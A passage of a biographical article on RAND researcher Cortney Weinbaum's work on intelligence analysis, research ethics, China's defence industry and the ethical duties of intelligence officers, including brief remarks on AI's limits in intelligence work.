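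They proposed five reforms. First, every inquiry would start from the assumption that an analyst needs all potentially relevant data, from every source. Second, agencies would design computer systems around the problems those systems have to solve, use common standards, and bring algorithms to the data instead of moving the data. Third, open sources, the subject of much of Weinbaum's other work, would supply the first layer of knowledge. Fourth, agencies would move analysts from processing a single stream of data, much like workers on a production line, to combining many streams.

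The fifth reform covered hiring, budgets, purchasing and research. Security clearances could take two years or more, so a recruit from the top of a fast-moving field might arrive with skills two years old. Contracting officers tended to choose the cheapest acceptable bid, and small innovation offices produced reforms that stalled when agencies tried to expand them.

Weinbaum and Shanahan acknowledged that the first reform threatened the "need to know" rule, under which officers see only the secrets their work requires. An algorithm might read files that the analyst using it had no clearance to see, and someone would then have to decide how far to trust the algorithm and how to audit it. As one answer, the 2025 directive requires that if an AI could plausibly reveal classified data it has been exposed to, its output must take the highest classification of all that data, unless existing guidance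 justifies another marking. A system that has read everything could therefore produce reports that very few people are allowed to read. Weinbaum had criticised much the same practice in her 2015 commentary on secrecy.

The article warns that a machine-learning system can be a "black box" that reaches answers its operators cannot explain. It cites AI systems that had invented languages their programmers could not read, and programs that had taught themselves game tactics people did not understand. These examples came from magazine articles, and neither involved intelligence work. Still, an analyst who cannot explain how a machine reached a warning will struggle to defend it to a policymaker.

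Weinbaum and Shanahan also warned that as agencies came to depend on machine learning, enemies would have more reason to falsify the data it used, and analysts would need training to recognise this. They admitted that their whole proposal risked over-reliance on technology. Systems that need large amounts of data might be of little use against a poorly equipped enemy in the mountains of Afghanistan, and a strong enemy might disable them. They therefore wanted agencies to keep people skilled in low-tech methods.

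The article reflects AI in 2018, when Maven's task was to recognise objects in video and general-purpose systems that write and reason were not yet widely used. By 2026 the White House was ordering agencies to give national security staff broad access to the most advanced commercial models, which can draft assessments as well as sort evidence. The article's division of work, which reserved most of the interpretation for people, therefore looks dated. The distinction between intelligence software and weapons has also become less clear. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposed in *Defining Autonomy* that software which combines sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right.

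Colonel Ranjan Prabhu, an artillery instructor, reviewed the article in detail in *Intelligence in a Data-driven Age by Cortney Weinbaum and John N.T. Shanahan* (2019) for the CLAWS Journal, published by an Indian military think tank. He called it a "must read" for India's intelligence community. He thought India needed machine learning even more urgently because it had a hostile neighbour to the west and an assertive one to the north, whose closed society yields little intelligence. He was also struck by a forecast that Weinbaum and Shanahan had quoted from Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, that China would dominate AI by 2030. Schmidt also expected China to be ahead by 2025, but it did not lead in the most capable models that year.

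Prabhu was more confident than the authors that AI could predict events. He praised a public database of world news for having "accurately" placed Osama bin Laden within 200 kilometres of his hiding place. A circle of that radius covers about 126,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of England. He repeated the warning about manipulated data but did not discuss systems whose answers cannot be explained.

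### Ethics across the sciences

Weinbaum returned to ethics with a much larger study, written with Eric Landree, Marjory Blumenthal, Tepring Piquado and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez. *Ethics in Scientific Research* (2019) examined how ethical rules arise and work in different sciences and countries. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the IC, paid for the study. Weinbaum and her co-authors hoped to help researchers in new fields, such as AI and neurotechnology, that had few rules of their own.

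The team began with the 200 most-cited articles from a search on research ethics and kept the 103 that were relevant. They added 44 codes of conduct and labelled passages in all 147 documents by topic. They then interviewed or consulted 15 experts based in the United States, Europe and China. Of the 147 documents, 78 came from medicine, veterinary science and biology, and only seven from computer and information science. The team acknowledged that counting citations favours older work, and that an article may attract citations because it is controversial.

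The report identifies ten ethical principles for research. Duty to society means that research must contribute to people's well-being. Researchers should manage conflicts of interest, act with integrity, work only within their competence and exercise professional discipline, which means helping colleagues behave ethically. They owe participants informed consent, privacy, freedom from exploitation and beneficence, meaning concern for their welfare. Nondiscrimination applies both to how researchers behave and to how they treat participants.

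Weinbaum and colleagues described these principles as generally common across disciplines, and explained most of the gaps by the absence of human or animal subjects; mathematicians, for instance, rarely need informed consent. Their counts suggest looser agreement. Beneficence, the most frequent principle, appeared in 63 of the 147 documents, and duty to society, which should apply to every field, in only 36. However, omitting a principle does not imply rejecting it, since an article on one ethical problem may have no reason to mention the others. The ten principles are best read as a careful synthesis rather than a list that most sciences have formally adopted.

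New research ethics rules often follow a scandal. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 was a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the United States strengthened its safeguards after the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Rules also change when a new science appears or when public values shift, as they have on privacy.

Penalties for breaking research ethics rules range from prison to embarrassment. The authors separated "hard law", which courts can enforce, from "soft law", which includes treaties, professional codes and employers' rules. A doctor who breaks a medical code may lose the right to practise, but an engineer expelled from a professional society may be able to keep working. Universities and laboratories have committees that review research on people, and journals can retract a paper, though usually long after any harm. The authors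 concluded that written codes are necessary but not enough, because competition for grants and jobs rewards researchers who cut corners. Training and the example of senior colleagues also matter.

IARPA, which funded the report, was concerned that tighter government rules might push researchers to work elsewhere. The report uses the term "ethics dumping" for moving research abroad to avoid the standards at home. For example, a drug company might test a medicine in a country where approval is quicker and many patients have no other way to get treatment. Defenders of the practice say that US regulators demand too much data, and that patients in poorer countries are often taking fewer other drugs that could confuse the results. The European Commission requires researchers it funds to follow European standards wherever they work. The San people of southern Africa have written their own code,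 which researchers must accept before studying them.

Funders cannot impose conditions on a company that pays for its own trials, so such conditions solve only part of the problem. The report also has no figures on how often strict rules drive research abroad. Its comparison of countries rests largely on the interviews, as the authors admitted, and they could not establish what normal practice was in China.

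Some of the newer problems they described bear directly on AI. One is bystander risk, the risk to people who never agreed to take part in a study. A volunteer in a Zika trial, for example, could infect a partner. Software can create a similar risk by inferring facts about a person from information that friends chose to share about themselves, and informed consent does little to protect that person.

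The study deliberately excluded military applications. It covered how scientists conduct research, not how others later use the results, which may not be known for years. This kept the project manageable but fits awkwardly with the study's first principle, that research should benefit society. A scientist can hardly judge whether work on face recognition will benefit society without considering who will use it. The study, which an intelligence agency paid for, also did not address when a system is too dangerous to build, a question Weinbaum had put to intelligence agencies in 2016.

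## Later RAND work, tradecraft ethics and current role, 2022 to 2026

Weinbaum was the first author of two RAND reports in 2022, one on how the US intelligence community analyses information and the other on China's arms industry. She returned to ethics in 2024 with a journal article on the professional duties of intelligence officers.

### Options for all-source analysis

In *Options for Strengthening All-Source Intelligence*, Weinbaum, Knopp and colleagues (2022) proposed ways for analysts to notice foreign interference sooner and to get unclassified assessments to everyone who needs them, including companies. When a foreign government spreads false stories in the United States, the people best placed to stop it may work for a private company. For example, if analysts discover fake accounts that a foreign spy service has set up before an election, the company that runs the social network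 can close them, but most of its staff have no security clearance and cannot read a secret warning.

Bradley Knopp, Soo Kim and Yuliya Shokh wrote the 50-page report with her. They also wanted to protect analysis from politicisation, or distortion to suit a political aim. That goal is in some tension with wider distribution, because an assessment that thousands of people can read may embarrass a president, who then has more reason to pressure the analysts who wrote it. But outside experts can check published evidence, which makes a distorted conclusion harder to defend. Weinbaum and colleagues called their ideas "game-changing", though only a trial inside an agency could show whether they work.

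Favere (2024), a CIA open-source specialist, cited Weinbaum's 2018 work in *Debating Open Source* among proposals to strengthen open-source intelligence inside the existing agencies. She agreed with the RAND researchers that change has to come from the top, but complained that most outside reformers ignore practical questions, such as how much sorting the data need before other analysts can use them, and whether the job mainly needs data analysts or people who know a country's language and history. Few of the reformers, she noted, had worked as open-source officers, and Weinbaum's own service was in technical collection.

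### China's defence industry

Congress required the China study in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, and the Pentagon's Foreign Investment Review office sponsored it. Weinbaum and nine co-authors finished the research in October 2021. *Assessing Systemic Strengths and Vulnerabilities of China's Defense Industrial Base* (Weinbaum, O'Connell et al., 2022) draws on a selection of the many existing studies of foreign arms industries to build a method that others could apply to any country. The method covers economics, governance, innovation, the workforce, manufacturing and raw materials.

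For raw materials, the team used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to measure how far a few countries dominate the supply of each mineral. The index adds up the squares of the countries' shares. If one country produces 80 per cent of a mineral and two others produce 10 per cent each, the score is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01, or 0.66. If ten countries produce a tenth each, the score is 0.1, and no single country can easily cut off the supply.

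According to RAND's research brief on the study, 37 minerals with military uses have a concentrated supply. China dominates 18 of them, countries with strong ties to China dominate 14, and the United States, Australia and Canada dominate the other five. Strong ties do not amount to Chinese control, though, as Brazil and South Africa, which both have such ties, also sell minerals to the United States.

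China's weaknesses lay mainly in what its factories had to buy abroad. Integrated circuits were its largest import, ahead of fuel and ore, and the most advanced ones came from Taiwan, South Korea and other economies friendly to the United States. China also imported computer-controlled milling machines and precision measuring tools. It relied on Russia, Ukraine and, to some degree, France for aircraft and naval engines.

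The researchers found that China produced more military patents than the United States, even after they adjusted for quality. China's adjusted output grew by 16 per cent a year from 2015 to 2019, while the American figure fell by about 6 per cent a year. But Chinese universities and companies rarely worked together, publishing 1,946 joint scientific papers in 2020, compared with 8,162 in the United States. The two countries are close rivals for first place in scientific output, so total output does not explain the gap.

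Weinbaum and colleagues wrote that "Xi Jinping can do anything, but he cannot do everything." Central control helped Beijing set priorities, but the whole industry could also follow the leadership into a mistake and neglect everything else.

The law also called for an account of what further intelligence the government needed, so the authors listed what they could not find. They could not establish the size of China's mineral stockpiles or how fast China uses them. Without those figures, nobody can tell how much an embargo would hurt, since a country that uses 1,000 tonnes of a metal a year can withstand a three-year embargo if it has 3,000 tonnes in store. They also lacked data on the quality of China's military software and on the companies that maintain its weapons. The study followed the order of work Weinbaum had recommended since 2018, which was to start with public information and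 use secret collection to fill the gaps.

Weinbaum made one finding sound firmer when she discussed the study with Kuo (2022) in *Assessing China's Defense Industrial Base*, an October interview for The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs. She said the team had found no evidence that China holds its arms suppliers to quality standards, but in the same sentence she referred to the "lack of standards" as a fact. Because China is a closed society, it may have standards that foreigners cannot see.

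Much of the trade data is also old, dating from 2019, and Weinbaum told Kuo that the war in Ukraine made future exports of Russian engines uncertain.

### Four duties for every officer

Most of Weinbaum's earlier proposals were for agencies to carry out. Weinbaum (2024), in *Intelligence Officers Have an Ethical Responsibility to Use Tradecraft*, turned to the individual. The 22-page article appeared in the International Journal of Intelligence and CounterIntelligence. She argued that choosing the right tools and methods is an ethical responsibility, and she divided it into four duties:

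- Officers should keep deepening their understanding of tradecraft.
- They should apply it effectively and appropriately.
- They should speak up when someone uses it poorly or not at all.
- They should teach anyone who asks for help, and anyone who does not know to ask.

A poor choice of method can be an ethical failing, because a president who reads an assessment can't inspect the recordings and translations behind it and may send people into danger based on it. The president has to trust that everyone involved did the work properly.

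The duties apply to soldiers and civilians, contractors and government staff, and junior and senior officers, in every discipline and career field. Suppose a contractor translates a general's words as "we will attack", when they could also mean "we could attack", and does not mention the doubt. An analyst who then handles the translation with perfect care will still mislead the president, because only the contractor knows about the problem.

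The same case helps explain Weinbaum's view that officers cannot hand the responsibility to technology, an ombudsman or a senior manager. The manager sees a confident English sentence. An ombudsman looks into complaints about analysis, and nobody has complained. Translation software might have produced the same sentence, and somebody would still have had to decide whether to trust it.

In 2016 Weinbaum wanted agencies to put a particular person in charge of AI risks. The 2024 duties fall on everyone, which makes it easy for each person to leave them to somebody else. The two ideas work better together, with a named person who has authority over a system and colleagues who tell that person when it goes wrong.

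The four duties are less useful to an officer who doubts whether an operation should happen at all, since excellent tradecraft can be used for a bad purpose. Scherf, a scholar at the University of St Andrews, has examined this problem for officers who recruit and run human sources and routinely lie to and manipulate people. He too wants to give individual officers more moral responsibility.

### Why a checklist is not enough

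Intelligence Community Directive 203 is the US standard for intelligence analysis. Barry Zulauf, a former ombudsman for the intelligence community's analysts, writes in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* that its main requirements are for analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, based on all available sources, and consistent with standards of tradecraft.

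The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law notes that there are nine of these tradecraft standards. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, express uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternative explanations. They must also make their work relevant to its reader, argue logically, explain any change from earlier judgements, judge accurately and use visual material where it helps.

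Weinbaum did not reject the directive. She objected to officers treating it as a checklist in place of their own responsibility. A reviewer who simply ticks off the standards can approve a bad report:

| What the directive requires | What the reviewer can tick | What the reviewer may miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Express uncertainty | The report says "likely", which the directive defines as a 55 to 80 per cent chance | The evidence supports only an even chance |
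| Consider alternatives | The report discusses a second explanation | The analyst chose one that was easy to dismiss |
| Use all available sources | The report cites five sources | The analyst never looked for public ones |

Still, checklists are useful. Pilots and surgeons rely on them because experts under pressure forget obvious steps, and an analyst with an hour to finish a warning may do the same. Weinbaum's objection is convincing only when a checklist replaces judgement rather than supporting it. Zulauf, who always wore a card listing the standards around his neck, similarly asked whether everyone actually paid attention to them.

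Weinbaum's 2021 commentary gives the example of Russia using social media to influence elections. A hypothetical case based on that example shows how the duties might work. An analyst has two vague intercepts and a report from an agent, and writes a draft concluding that Russia may be considering a campaign. The campaign has already begun, with 300 accounts posting identical messages within minutes of one another. The draft still passes a quick review because it describes its sources, states its uncertainty and offers an alternative.

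An analyst who had learned to study social media would have looked for the accounts and included them. Otherwise, a colleague could have asked why the draft had no public sources, and an open-source specialist could have shown the analyst how to find them. Any of them might have prevented the mistake. But Weinbaum had also blamed the agencies themselves in 2021. An analyst whose office computer cannot open the social network needs different equipment as well as a stronger sense of duty.

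### A code of ethics and the limits of AI

Weinbaum discussed the article on 10 March 2025 in a podcast interview, Federal News Network's *Ethics and intelligence* (2025). According to the network's summary, she argued that recent intelligence failures stemmed from bad tradecraft. The network also wrote that, unlike many professions, the intelligence community has no code of ethics.

That is not literally true, because the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had published its Principles of Professional Ethics for the Intelligence Community years earlier. The seven principles are mission, truth, lawfulness, integrity, stewardship, excellence and diversity. Under them, officers are to provide intelligence objectively and keep improving their craft, which covers part of what Weinbaum asked for.

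A common code was already under discussion in 2012, when students at the National Intelligence University presented six drafts at a conference. According to *Codes of Ethics*, an account of the debate, they could not agree whether to call the result a code, a creed, an ethos or a set of core values. The community already had a short ethos statement, "Service, Integrity and Accountability". By 2022, there was enough official guidance for *Connecting the Intelligence Ethics Debate to Practice*, an academic study, to analyse its themes systematically.

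The claim is easier to defend if "code" means rules like those for doctors, who can lose the right to practise for breaking them. No professional body licenses intelligence analysts or can bar them from the profession. The seven principles are also very general. They do not cover what an officer should do about a colleague's poor methods, and Weinbaum's duties to speak up and to teach add most on this point.

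Federal News Network also reported her view that officers must understand the technology they use, including its limitations, as the IC relies more on AI. The University of Virginia's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* describes one such limitation. A speaker at the panel of former officials and industry experts warned that AI models favour recent information. For example, if an army holds a large exercise near its border every September, a model that gives most weight to the past month's reports may describe this year's exercise as an alarming build-up. An analyst who knows about the bias will ask for the figures from the previous five Septembers.

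Wayne McCool, a former senior intelligence official on the panel, was more optimistic. He thought AI could help analysts judge how confident to be, as long as experts knew how to fit it into their work. Weinbaum set a similar condition, since an officer who cannot judge an AI's methods can only check whether its text sounds right.

### Individual duty and political pressure

A sense of duty may not be much protection against a powerful superior. If ten officers see a flawed assessment and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of objecting, the chance that at least one objects is about 89 per cent, which is a good reason to give everyone the duty to object. But if the agency then punishes someone for speaking up and each officer's chance falls to 2 per cent, the chance of any objection drops to about 18 per cent, because pressure from the top affects all ten officers at once.

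There is evidence of such pressure under presidents of both parties. The Intercept (2024) reported that a RAND study quoted John Gentry, a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, on the Obama years. He said superiors told analysts to avoid terms that might prompt criticism of the administration's policy, and that analysts left out subjects that could displease their superiors. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, described harsher pressure under President Trump in 2026, including retaliation against analysts even for work they had done years before.

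Leaders can also use the language of good tradecraft against analysts. In July 2025 the CIA released a critical review of the methods behind the intelligence community's assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. The agency's director said agency heads at the time had created a politically charged environment. According to Wiggins (2025), the assessment's retired principal author replied that no superior had interfered with the findings on Russia and called the review a political move.

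The CIA later retracted or revised 19 reports, saying it wanted to remove bias and restore objectivity. The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* recounts that several former officials read the three reports the agency published and questioned its reasons. Each side in these disputes could say it was speaking up about poor tradecraft, but a clear record of sources and reasoning at least gives outsiders a basis for judging their claims.

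An ombudsman has some of the independence that an ordinary officer lacks. In *Independent IC Analytic Ombudsman's on Politicization of Intelligence*, Zulauf found that the intelligence community had not always met its responsibility to be objective, and recommended reforms. But such an investigation usually comes after policymakers have read the analysis, and it depends on officers willing to describe what happened.

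Weinbaum conceded that her four duties would not cure politicisation, but called them "an important layer of protection against poor intelligence". That modest claim holds despite the objection, because officers can still learn, work carefully and teach under hostile leadership. Speaking up is the duty most vulnerable to such leadership, and officers need others to protect them from reprisals.

### RAND posts and outside roles

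Weinbaum was a project associate at RAND in October 2015 and a senior management scientist by October 2022, when Kuo interviewed her. Federal News Network gave her the same title in a March 2025 interview. The dates of her promotions are not public. Undated profiles also call her a "senior national security researcher" (INSA) and a "senior researcher" (Government Executive, a news site for federal managers), which may describe her work rather than separate posts. Dated public work by her after the March 2025 interview is hard to find.

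Her speciality has changed from intelligence and cyber topics, listed in her older AIP profile, to intelligence and space, listed in her INSA and Meridian profiles. Both newer profiles credit her with identifying new technologies and their effects on "space architectures", meaning how satellites, ground stations and the links between them fit together. Neither names a particular space study, although her 2017 paper on signals intelligence dealt with commercial satellites and the jamming of satellite signals.

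She also works on Track 2 dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from different countries, held alongside formal diplomacy. According to her undated Meridian profile, she has "participated in" such dialogues. Her profile at the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), also undated, describes her as leading them for RAND with "select countries", along with RAND's other international engagements. The countries and subjects are not public. Both profiles list her as a member of INSA's Advisory Committee.
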